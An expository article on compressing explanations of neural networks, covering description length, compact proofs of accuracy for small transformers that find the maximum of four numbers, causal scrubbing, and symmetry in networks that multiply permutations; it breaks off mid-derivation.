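# Exploiting repeated structure to compress explanations of large neural networks

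## Networks, explanations and description length

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. What it computes depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Engineers choose the general form of the function and a training procedure, which gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large body of examples. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody chooses them individually. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained network's weights produce its behaviour. An explanation of a large network is useful only if it is far shorter than the weights, or if checking it takes far less computation than running the network on every input. The best reason to hope for a short explanation is that networks often repeat the same computation in many places,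 sometimes exactly and sometimes approximately.

### The parts of a network

Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from an input, so they change with each input. The smallest unit is the neuron, which multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of such layers would amount to a single matrix multiplication and would need little explanation.

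Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of activations, called the residual stream, for each token position. Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers add to that vector. An attention head carries information between positions. For each position, it computes a weight for each earlier position and adds the weighted mixture of their contents. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the inputs to a larger set of neurons, applies ReLU or a similar function to each, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream at any layer as the sum of the initial vector for the input and everything the heads and MLP layers have added so far,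 leaving aside a rescaling step. Researchers can study those contributions one at a time.

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that stands for one property of the input, for instance that the text is in French. A component is a place where computation happens, whereas a feature is, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, a hypothesis about the variables that the model uses. Features often do not match components one to one, since a single neuron or attention head may respond to several unrelated properties. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that neurons, heads and layers do not give a natural way to divide up a network. Explaining a network therefore requires finding the right pieces before describing them.

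### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

A mechanistic explanation describes how a particular network's weights compute its outputs. For example, researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Saying that it "adds the two numbers and takes the remainder" correctly predicts the outputs but doesn't explain how the network computes them. People would add using carries. Sharkey and colleagues recount that the network had instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and that researchers understood this only in retrospect.

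Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps to match too, layer by layer. They add that a mechanistic explanation should refer to things that exist inside the network, trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and make predictions that a test could refute.

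Writing down every multiplication and addition that the network performs on an input trivially satisfies all of these requirements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this the straightforward explanation. It is causal, complete and perfectly accurate, and it is even a formal proof that the network gives that output on that input. It is still a bad explanation, because it does not compress the original weights and treats every input as a separate case. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from computer science. Although a network's list of matrices could be called an algorithm, it only restates the program, and an algorithm ought to be a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that implement it.

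Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, compared a network with the code that trains it. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, all open to inspection, but nobody the two knew felt that they understood how it distinguished a cat from a dog. They took compactness to be a condition of understanding, at least so far, and illustrated this with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player needs only three rules to never lose, while no such short list exists for Go.

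They also suspected that capable networks resemble Go. Much of what such a network stores comes from the world, including many facts that can't be derived from others, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. This is a serious argument against hoping to explain a language model in one page. It has less force against the more modest aim of shortening the explanation, because a thousand unrelated facts may share one procedure for storing and retrieving them. An explanation can then describe the procedure once, perhaps briefly, and attach the facts as a long table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They regard it as a precondition for the field's success, but that isn't evidence that it is true.

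Brevity alone does not make an explanation. A zip file of a network's weights is shorter than the weights but doesn't explain the network any better. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) illustrate this in *Why We Care About Understanding* with an example from astronomy. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws, while a stenographer could have shortened the same record by using shorthand. On their account, Kepler's compression differs because he had a model of how the quantities depend on one another. Observations that such a model can predict don't need to be stored separately. Brevity is therefore a by-product of understanding, and it is a good measure only for comparing explanations that already describe the computation.

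### The two-part code

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. For explanations the useful version has two parts. Suppose that a sender wants a receiver to end up with an exact copy of a network. The sender transmits an explanation, and then whatever the receiver still lacks in order to rebuild the network from it:

L(explanation) + L(network given the explanation)

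Here L stands for length in bits. The formula comes from the minimum description length principle in statistics, where a sender transmits a hypothesis and then the data, encoded with the hypothesis's help. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies it to explanations of networks. The explanation term measures complexity, and the correction term measures faithfulness, since it is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the model.

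Adding the two terms prevents an explanation from scoring well just by being short or just by being accurate. "It is a function from text to text" is very short, but it leaves the corrections to specify the entire network. The full list of weights needs no corrections, but it is as long as the network. Either way, the total is about the length of that list. The total is shorter only when the explanation captures a real regularity in the network.

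A small example shows how this works. Take a weight matrix with 256 rows and 256 columns, and store each entry in 16 bits. Entry by entry, the matrix takes 65,536 × 16 = 1,048,576 bits. Now suppose that it consists of 16 copies of one block of 64 rows and 64 columns, laid out in a four-by-four grid. The block has 4,096 entries and takes 65,536 bits. Each of the 16 places also needs a pointer to the block. At four bits per pointer, enough to choose from a catalogue of 16 different blocks, the pointers add 64 bits. The description is now 65,600 bits long, about a sixteenth of the plain list. (With a single block in the catalogue the pointers could cost nothing at all. They hardly matter here.)

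Training seldom produces exact copies. Suppose that every entry of every copy differs from the shared block by between −8 and +7 of the smallest steps that the 16-bit format can express. Recording each deviation takes 4 bits, so the 65,536 deviations take 262,144 bits, four times as many as the block itself. Other patterns of deviation take more or fewer bits. If only one entry in 100 differs from the block, for example, listing the exceptions takes fewer bits, with 16 for the address of each and 16 for its true value.

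| How the copies differ from the shared block | Explanation (bits) | Corrections (bits) | Total (bits) | Plain list ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 65,600 | 0 | 65,600 | 16.0 |
| One entry in 100 has a different value | 65,600 | 20,960 | 86,560 | 12.1 |
| Every entry deviates, 4 bits each | 65,600 | 262,144 | 327,744 | 3.2 |
| Every entry deviates, 8 bits each | 65,600 | 524,288 | 589,888 | 1.8 |
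| Every entry deviates, 15 bits each | 65,600 | 983,040 | 1,048,640 | just under 1 |

In the 4-bit row, a deviation of eight steps is about 0.01% of the range of a 16-bit entry, and a plot of the matrix would look like 16 identical tiles. The saving has still dropped from a factor of 16 to a factor of 3.2. Adding copies spreads the bits for the shared block more thinly, but each copy needs its own corrections, so with 16-bit entries and 4-bit deviations the factor can never exceed 16 ÷ 4 = 4. In the last row, the two-part code is longer than the plain list by the 64 bits needed for the pointers.

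Most deviations of that size probably make no difference to what the network does, so it seems perverse to devote so much of the description to them. The corrections could instead restore only the network's outputs, not its exact weights. Or one could set a tolerance and look for the shortest explanation that stays within it. Gauderis and colleagues recommend this, on the grounds that the true network is fully known and there is no measurement noise to trade against. The explanation then describes an idealised network that the real one only approximates. That is often the sensible choice, but anyone who wants to conclude something about the real network still has to show that the neglected deviations are harmless.

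Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the general formula for exact copies in *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs*. A network with n weights at q bits each takes nq bits as a plain list. If k different blocks of s weights fill all m places, ksq + m⌈log₂ k⌉ bits are enough, up to a constant, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. They train networks under the constraint that every block must come from the catalogue of k blocks, rather than searching for such blocks in finished networks. The corrections are therefore zero by construction, and they report little or no loss of performance. Their evidence for networks without the constraint is more indirect. They compared the estimated complexity of the weights before and after training in a sample of 200 pretrained models of up to 100 million weights, and interpreted the reduction as a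 sign that training creates repeated structure.

The description length of a network's weights can only be estimated. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the weights and then stops, and no algorithm can compute it in general. Any description that someone finds gives an upper bound on this length, but a shorter one may exist that uses a regularity nobody has noticed.

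### What the length depends on

A description length is relative to a language. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) writes each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 becomes 1/10, which takes few bits to describe, while 0.02234 becomes 1117/50,000, which takes many more, although it is the smaller number. The binary format of ordinary computers cannot represent 0.1 exactly. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) builds on the classical invariance theorem to show that the lengths of the best two-part codes agree up to a constant that does not depend on the data. This constant is negligible for very large objects, but for one circuit inside one network it may well be larger than the difference between two rival explanations. In that case, the comparison is meaningful only if both explanations use the same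 language.

Precision is part of that language. A code for weights has to round them somewhere, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two terms. In the example above, storing the entries in 12 bits instead of 16 would round away roughly three in four of the small deviations. A shorter code can also consist of pieces that are less familiar to a human reader. Gauderis and colleagues separate the length of a description of a network's pieces and their wiring, which a program can measure, from the effort of relating those pieces to concepts a person already has, which varies from reader to reader.

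Sparse weights (mostly zeros) and small weights are often used as measures of simplicity, but neither guarantees a short description, because even a tiny number can have many digits. Abudy and colleagues observe that a network could in principle store an entire body of text in the digits of one weight. They also tested very small networks on tasks such as predicting strings of correctly matched parentheses, which a network with a 113-bit description does perfectly. They started a search from that network, with its architecture fixed, under several penalties. Penalising description length kept the description at 113 bits. Penalising the absolute size of weights, which favours zeros, led to 259 bits. Penalising their squared size led to 408 bits, more than the 355 bits reached with no penalty on the weights.

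### Four kinds of structure

An explanation of a real network can use four regularities that recur in the literature. They differ mainly in how much the corrections must account for.

A symmetry is a change to the input, or to the network's parts, that leaves the computation the same or alters it in a known way. Swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, along with the weights into and out of each, leaves the output exactly the same. Other symmetries emerge in training and hold only approximately. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes families of neurons in image models that vary along a single variable such as orientation, scale or hue, with the weights between them organised in the same way. An explanation can describe one member of the family and give the rule that turns it into the others. A related term, equivariance, means that transforming the input transforms the output correspondingly,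 as when rotating a picture rotates the pattern of responses.

Weight sharing means that the architecture requires a network to use the same weights at several places or steps. A transformer applies the same MLP layer at every token position, so one description of that layer is enough whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. Weight sharing is always exact, so its correction term is zero.

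A motif is a small pattern of computation that training has produced several times in similar but not identical form. (Bakhtiarifard and colleagues use the word only for blocks that match exactly.) Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it, which helps a model continue a repeated phrase. A language model may have several, each with its own weights. The 4-bit row of the table should cause the most worry for motifs, since their copies match only approximately.

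A module is a part of a network that can be explained largely without reference to the other parts. For example, a classifier that names both the animal in a picture and its colour might have one group of neurons for each task. Modules shorten the explanation more through absent connections than through copies. Two layers of 200 neurons each have 40,000 connections between them. If each layer splits evenly into two groups that do not interact, half of those connections are zero, and one sentence can describe all 20,000. No correction is needed when the connections between the groups are exactly zero. In trained networks they are more often small but nonzero, so the explanation needs a correction to account for them.

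Two questions apply to all four: how much shorter an explanation is once it includes the corrections, and whether a shorter explanation also makes a network easier to verify. Here, easier verification means that someone could use the explanation to prove a guarantee about the network's performance with less computation than running the network on every input.

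## Proof length: measuring an explanation by the cost of checking it

Description length counts the bits needed to write an explanation, but not the work needed to draw a conclusion from it. Gauderis and colleagues note that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power. Anyone who wants a guarantee about a network has limited computing power, so the computation needed to check the guarantee matters too. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured explanations by turning each one into a proof that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy, then recording how much computation the proof took to check and how high an accuracy it guaranteed.

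### A program and an argument

Every theorem in this approach gives a lower bound b on a network's average score over a chosen distribution of inputs. If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the network's accuracy. The aim is to prove as high a bound as possible.

The proof has two parts. The first is a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument, Q, that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running C on the weights of a particular network gives b, and Q guarantees that b is a valid bound. Jason Gross, the lead author, told Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), that C is ordinary machine-learning code and that Q is so far a pen-and-paper argument, though a proof assistant could check it. Q is short compared with the record of running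 C, and it serves for every network of the same design. The researchers therefore take the length of the proof to be the cost of running C, in arithmetic operations. (Q is about exact real numbers, while computers round. Gross and colleagues leave that gap to future work.)

C is a verifier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a verifier as a program that takes the weights and an explanation as inputs, whereas Gross and colleagues build the explanation into the design of C. Two designs need no explanation. C can return 0 without looking at the weights, which takes no computation and gives a vacuous bound, or it can use brute force, running the network on every input and counting the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. C could also run the network on half the inputs and count the rest as wrong, which would certify about half the accuracy with half the computation.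 Varying the fraction of inputs gives a straight line between the two extremes, which Gross described to Filan as the baseline of no understanding. A bound above this line counts in an explanation's favor.

A false explanation can't produce a false bound, because Q holds for all weights and C uses the worst case for anything the explanation omits. It can only make the bound loose. For example, someone might wrongly conclude that a network that finds the largest of several numbers attends to the smallest. A program built on that idea would find little attention on the smallest number and certify few inputs or none. Gross gave this as one reason for using proofs. If an automated system that generates explanations is rewarded for short proofs with tight bounds, it can't score well by producing labels that merely sound plausible.

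Random sampling would estimate average accuracy with far less computation than a proof. Ten thousand random inputs are enough to estimate an accuracy near 99.9% to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But a sample gives only a probable answer and can miss rare failures. Sampling also takes the same amount of computation no matter how well we understand the network, so that amount can't be used to measure an explanation.

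### The cost of finding a proof

Proof length doesn't count the work of finding the proof. One multiplication is enough to check that 8,051 = 83 × 97, however long the factors took to find. Some of the proofs below use a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of size. Gross and colleagues count the work of checking that the patterns are valid and add up to the matrix, but not the work of computing them. Proof length also excludes the time researchers spend studying the network.

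Proof length doesn't count the work of finding the proof. This is reasonable in a measure of explanations, since an explanation is equally good whether it took an afternoon or a year to find, and one person can find a proof that many others then check. But *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies the need to write a proof by hand for each model and task as the key bottleneck to scaling the method. It outlines a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns one set of features to reconstruct the activations at many layers. Any model with a crosscoder could then have a proof without someone writing it by hand. So far the resulting bounds are vacuous for a full model, although not for a single MLP layer.

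### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the method on a task small enough to check by brute force. The input is a list of four numbers from 0 to 63, each a single token, and the correct output is the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the total. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head, no MLP, and 8,320 weights. Their average accuracy over all possible lists is 99.92%.

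A network this simple has a short formula. Call the four numbers t₁ to t₄. Leaving aside the effects of position, which are tiny, the network gives each possible answer r the score

score(r) = a₁V(t₁, r) + a₂V(t₂, r) + a₃V(t₃, r) + a₄V(t₄, r) + D(t₄, r)

and outputs the answer with the highest score. V(t, r) is how much attending to the number t raises the score of r, and D is a direct contribution from the last number. The attention weights a₁ to a₄ are positive and add up to 1. Each is proportional to exp(S(t₄, tᵢ)), where S measures how strongly the last position attends to the number tᵢ. S, V and D are each tables with 64 rows and 64 columns, which anyone can compute from the weights by multiplying matrices.

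The researchers found that all 151 networks use the same mechanism, which is to attend to the largest number and copy it. S hardly depends on the last number, and it rises by about 1.24 for each step up in tᵢ. Because attention depends exponentially on S, a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and nearly 500 times as much as the number five below. V then raises the score of the attended number above that of every other answer, except for numbers up to about 6. Only about one list in 7,000 consists entirely of those numbers. D contributes little.

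### From 16.8 million lists to 178,816 cases

The first compact proof uses only part of that explanation and treats everything else as error. Gross told Filan that its one insight is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token.

On the list 12, 50, 31, 20, the network answers correctly if 50 scores higher than every wrong answer. Replacing the 31 with a second 12, or the 12 with a second 31, gives two purer lists, 12, 50, 12, 20 and 31, 50, 31, 20. Gross and colleagues prove that, for each wrong answer, 50's margin over it on the original list lies between its margins on the two purer lists. So if the network gets both purer lists right, it must also get the original right.

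The result holds basically because a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged. But the weights here aren't fixed, since changing one number alters how much attention all the others receive. Assuming the worst possible weights would give a bound of 0%, because the network fails if it gives no attention to the largest number. Most of the formal argument shows that the result still holds when the weights change according to the attention formula.

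C therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other that may appear several times. It assumes the least favourable order and adds the worst possible effect of position. There are 178,816 cases, counting each possible number of copies separately. This is on the order of 64³ = 262,144, so the researchers call it the cubic proof.

Each case covers many lists. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other two places hold numbers below 50. C makes 50 checks, one for each number from 0 to 49. If all succeed, it can certify 3 × 50² = 7,500 lists, where 3 is the number of possible places for the 50. If one number fails, C discards every list containing it and certifies 3 × 49² = 7,203. The network may well be right on most of the 297 discarded lists, but C doesn't check them individually.

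The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million, and certifies an average accuracy of 95.3%. Gross and colleagues say brute force takes 2⁴⁷ operations. That looks high, since a rough count of the arithmetic for a network with 8,320 weights gives about 2⁴⁰. Even by the lower count, the cubic proof is about 30,000 times shorter than brute force. With 2²⁵ operations, C could run the network on about 500 of the 16.8 million lists.

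The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with the length of the list. Each extra number multiplies the operations brute force needs by at least 64 but adds little to the cubic proof, because the cases still involve only three different numbers. For lists of 20 numbers, the researchers estimate that brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which nobody could carry out. The cubic proof takes about 2²⁹ and runs in under two minutes. The bound it certifies loosens as the lists get longer, from 94.1% for five numbers to 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for 20.

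### Compressing the computation, not the network

Gross stressed to Filan that a compact proof compresses the record of running the network on every input, not the network itself. In the cubic proof, for example, C first multiplies out the weights into five tables: S, V, D and two smaller ones for position. They hold 3 × 64 × 64 + 2 × 64 × 4 = 12,800 numbers, about 1.5 times as many as the network's 8,320 weights. The tables are therefore a longer description of the network than a plain list of its weights, but they make the proof much shorter because C computes each entry once and looks it up in every case that needs it.

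Gross gave crosscoders as a second example. A crosscoder usually has many more features than the network has dimensions, so it can be larger than what it describes. But if only a few features are active on each input, there may be less to compute for that input.

A very short description can also take a lot of computation to check. "It computes the maximum" describes what these networks do, and a list of exceptions, about 13,000 for an average network, would make it exact. But the description doesn't refer to the weights, so it proves nothing about any particular network, and the only way to verify it is to run the network on every list.

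Proof length also has a natural minimum, because checking a claim about particular weights normally requires reading them all, even if they follow a simple pattern. Gross suggested that the shortest proof worth aiming for may be one that takes a number of operations proportional to the number of weights. In this experiment, that would be roughly 2¹³ operations, while the shortest proofs took about 2²¹.

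### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

A proof with fewer than 64³ steps has to use more of the explanation. The researchers wrote 100 of these sub-cubic proofs, which combine a few shortcuts in different ways.

Small numbers receive little attention, so one shortcut is for C to check them as a group instead of separately. C picks a gap g, groups all numbers at least g below the largest, and assumes the worst attention and the worst effect on the scores found anywhere in the group. That leaves about 6,300 cases. C counts the network as wrong on any list that contains a smaller number closer than g to the largest.

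If a proof could certify the network only on lists whose largest number exceeds every smaller number by at least g, with g the same for all lists, it would cover about ((65 − g)/64)⁴ of them. That is 94% for a gap of 2 and 72% for a gap of 6. In the actual proofs g varies from case to case, and the best sub-cubic strategy in the main comparison certifies 70%, about the same as a fixed gap of 6. The networks themselves are usually correct even when the gap is 1.

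Another shortcut is to find the worst case for each of two parts of the network separately. Suppose the margin of the right answer is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where f and g are now functions and x, y and z each have 64 possible values. Finding the smallest margin directly takes 64³ = 262,144 steps. Minimising f and g separately takes 2 × 64² = 8,192, but the two minimums may occur at different values of y, so their sum may be lower than the margin of any real input.

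The "mean+diff" trick reduces this error. It splits g into its average over z, which depends only on y, and the difference from that average. C adds the average to f before minimising, so that the large effects of y can cancel. It minimises the difference separately. In the following example, each variable has only two values.

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f, for the two values of x | 11, 12 | 1, 2 |
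| g, for the two values of z | −10, −8 | 0, 1 |
| Mean of g | −9 | 0.5 |
| Smallest value of f + mean of g | 2 | 1.5 |
| Smallest value of g − mean of g | −1 | −0.5 |

The smallest true margin is 1, either from 11 − 10 or from 1 + 0, so the network is always correct. Minimising f and g separately gives 1 − 10 = −9, and C would have to count the network as wrong. With the trick, the bound is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is slightly below the true minimum but still positive, so C can certify the inputs. The bound is valid for any f and g, but it is close to the true minimum only when g varies much less with z than with y. Knowing where this holds in the network is a small piece of mechanistic understanding.

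The third shortcut replaces a table with a simpler one. S consists almost entirely of a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", which is about 620 times stronger than the next pattern in its singular value decomposition. C can compute with that pattern alone and bound the remainder's effect. The same shortcut works for D.

The table gives average results for the 151 networks. Its last column shows unexplained dimensions, the numbers still needed to specify a network's behaviour given the structure that the proof assumes.

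| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Simplified S | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Simplified S, cruder limit on the remainder | 2²² | 0.284 | 2¹² |
| Simplified D | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 2¹³ |
| Simplified D, cruder limit on the remainder | 2²¹ | 0.000003 | 2¹³ |
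| S never multiplied out | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |
| Neither S nor D multiplied out | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 2¹³ |

The mean+diff trick doubles the certified accuracy with almost no extra computation. At the other extreme, a bound of 0.000003 certifies about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. These are probably lists that repeat one number four times, which C handles separately. Every row uses the same networks, so the low bounds are due entirely to the proofs. Their small leftover terms add up to a large error when C must use the worst case for each.

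The proofs in the lower half of the table use the most detailed explanations, yet they are no shorter than the plain sub-cubic proof. All of them still multiply out V in full, so at this size, saving computation elsewhere makes little difference. Doubling the range of numbers to 128 didn't change this. The detailed proofs' only advantage in length is that parts of their computation would grow more slowly in a larger network. Gross and colleagues couldn't find a way to handle V with less computation, and they suspect this is partly because they don't understand how the network copies numbers using so few dimensions.

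### Does a better explanation give a better proof?

Unexplained dimensions are meant to measure how much understanding a proof contains. To compute them, one finds every part of the network that the proof treats as a black box and counts the numbers needed to specify what each box does. Brute force treats the whole network as one box with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof has five boxes, which are the five tables. They have 12,800 entries in total, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two. Treating S as a single pattern removes most of one table's entries from the count.

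Across all 102 strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter. Gross and colleagues call the correlation suggestive, but some of it follows from the definitions. A proof with large black boxes is almost bound to be long because C has to work through each box entry by entry. The big drop in unexplained dimensions, from 2³⁰ to 2¹⁴, also comes from the simplest insight. The sub-cubic proofs differ from one another by a factor of about two in this measure, and among them it is a poor predictor of length.

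Proof length trades off against the tightness of the bound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the best available combinations as a frontier, where nobody can shorten the proof without loosening the bound, and they hold that a good explanation pushes this frontier outward. In the experiment, the frontier runs from brute force through the cubic proof to the best sub-cubic proofs. Moving from brute force to the cubic proof lowers certified accuracy by under five percentage points and shortens the proof by a factor of at least 30,000. Moving from there to the best sub-cubic proofs lowers accuracy by another 25 points and shortens the proof by a further factor of 16.

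Across all proof strategies, more understanding goes with worse bounds, because the proofs that use the most understanding also compress the most. Among similar proofs, more understanding goes with better bounds. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A fair test of an explanation therefore has to compare proofs of about the same length.

Gross and colleagues made one such comparison, using the proofs that replace S with its strongest pattern. The replacement is more faithful in networks where the ratio of the strongest pattern to the second strongest is larger. If faithfulness matters, the same proof should give tighter bounds for these networks, and it did. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, a linear fit on this ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds between networks (R² = 0.41).

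The evidence is weak, though. A network one standard deviation above the average ratio has a predicted bound only about 2.6 percentage points higher, and R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 when the researchers repeated the analysis on other versions of the task. The test also applies one explanation to many networks, which may differ in other ways that affect the bound, rather than comparing a better and a worse explanation of the same network. The mean+diff rows come closer to that comparison. They add one correct fact about where the network varies, and the bound rises from 35% to 70% with the same networks and the same proof length.

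### Causal scrubbing

An older method tests explanations without proving anything. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed swapping activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies they are interchangeable. If the explanation is right, the swaps should leave the network's performance unchanged.

Suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, one component checks whether the first number is greater than 3, another does the same for the second number, and the output depends on whether either check succeeds. The first component should then behave the same on the inputs 5, 6, 7 and 8, 0, 4, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The tester can therefore replace that component's activation on one input with its activation on the other. Any component that the explanation doesn't mention can take its activation from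 a randomly chosen input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, makes all these replacements at once, and measures how much of the network's performance survives, where 100% is the performance of the intact network and 0% is what remains after shuffling the correct answers at random.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Two versions of their explanation preserved 88% and 84% of performance, and a more specific one that combined them preserved 72%. In a two-layer language model, they also tested the standard account of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated phrases. The simple version preserved only 35%. Allowing information to flow along several more paths raised this to 86% but made the explanation more complicated.

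Both methods disturb whatever the explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing replaces it with typical values from other inputs, while a proof has to allow for the worst possible values. Small leftover terms therefore affect scrubbing much less, and it works on networks for which every known compact proof is vacuous. But it gives no guarantee, and Redwood Research warn that a false or incomplete explanation can pass. For instance, if two properties of the input always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them a component detects.

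Causal scrubbing also has no natural measure of length. An explanation that treats the entire network as a single component permits no replacements, so it scores 100% while explaining nothing. More specific explanations permit more replacements and tend to score lower, as in the parentheses example, and the score alone doesn't show whether the extra detail justifies the drop. Compact proofs address this by counting the computation needed to check them, and treating the network as one component requires as much computation as brute force.

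Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later commented that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to give up such work within months. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. A lack of such explanations is a more serious problem for compact proofs than for scrubbing. An explanation that preserves 86% of performance under typical replacements may still be useful to a researcher, but a proof must account for the worst case in everything it leaves out.

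## Symmetry: checking one case in place of many

The cubic proof for finding the largest of four numbers was short because each check covered many lists. A symmetry can let one check cover even more inputs. If a network treats a whole class of inputs alike, checking one of them is enough.

### One check per class

Two inputs belong to the same class if one of the symmetry's changes turns one into the other. Suppose each change affects the network's output and the correct answer in the same known way. Then if the network is right on one member of a class, it is right on all of them. A verifier needs only one check per class, so the number of checks ideally falls by a factor equal to the number of inputs divided by the number of classes.

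The networks that find the largest of four numbers have a small symmetry of this kind. Apart from tiny effects of position, their scores stay the same when the first three numbers are reordered. The last number has a separate role, so it must stay in place. The lists 12, 50, 31, 20 and 31, 12, 50, 20 are therefore in the same class. The 16,777,216 lists fall into 2,928,640 classes, for an ideal saving of a factor of 5.7. The saving can't exceed a factor of six, because three numbers can be ordered in only six ways. In general, a symmetry consisting of k different changes saves at most a factor of k.

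Some tasks have far more symmetry. Suppose a network adds hours on a 12-hour clock and gives a score to each of the 12 possible answers. Suppose also that moving either input forward by some number of hours moves all the scores forward by the same number. The scores for 9 + 5 are then the scores for 0 + 0 moved forward 14 hours, which is the same as 2 hours on a clock. If the network scores 0 highest for 0 + 0, it must score 2 highest for 9 + 5, which is correct. Moving the inputs forward from 0 + 0 can produce any pair of hours, so all 144 pairs belong to a single class and only one needs to be checked.

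This saving is ideal because it assumes that the network has the symmetry exactly.

### Multiplying permutations

The hours of a clock form a group under addition. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. One element changes nothing (adding 0 hours), and every element has an inverse that undoes it (adding 7 hours undoes adding 5). The rule must also be associative, meaning that a string of elements gives the same result wherever the brackets are placed.

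The six ways of rearranging the numbers 1, 2 and 3, called permutations, also form a group. Each permutation sends each number to one of the three, and the product xy means applying y first and then x. Order matters here, unlike on a clock. If x swaps 1 and 2 while y swaps 2 and 3, then xy sends 3 to 1, but yx sends 3 to 2. The inverse of x, written x⁻¹, undoes x.

The group S5 consists of the 120 permutations of five numbers, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs to multiply. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 small networks on this task, each from a different random start. The training data was a random sample 40% as large as the full set of pairs, and the networks learned to multiply essentially all 14,400 correctly. Their design did not encode the fact that the 120 inputs were permutations.

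Each network has one layer of 128 neurons. For inputs x and y, it gives each possible answer z the score

score(z) = Σₙ outₙ(z) · ReLU[leftₙ(x) + rightₙ(y)] + bias(z)

where the sum runs over the neurons. Each neuron n therefore amounts to three lists of 120 numbers, one for each input and one for the output.

### How the weights produce the symmetry

Wu and colleagues found that the neurons form circuits with a common design. The simplest has 25 neurons, one for each pair (i, j) of numbers from 1 to 5, though several real neurons may share one of these roles. It is based on five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each permutation of the numbers corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the points in the same way. Wu and colleagues call such a set of points a ρ-set. The circuit also has a fixed direction in that space, and h(k) is the height of point k, measured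 along that direction.

In this circuit, neuron (i, j) receives h(x⁻¹(i)) from the first input and −h(y(j)) from the second. It adds them and applies ReLU, so its activation is the difference between two heights, or zero if the difference is negative. It subtracts this activation from the score of every answer z that sends j to i. This describes the whole circuit, apart from an overall scale and a constant that is the same for all answers.

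The total subtracted from the score of z is

penalty(z) = Σⱼ ReLU[h(x⁻¹(z(j))) − h(y(j))]

This seems to depend on x, y and z separately. But y only rearranges the five numbers, so one can relabel the terms of the sum by k = y(j) instead of j. The same five terms then read

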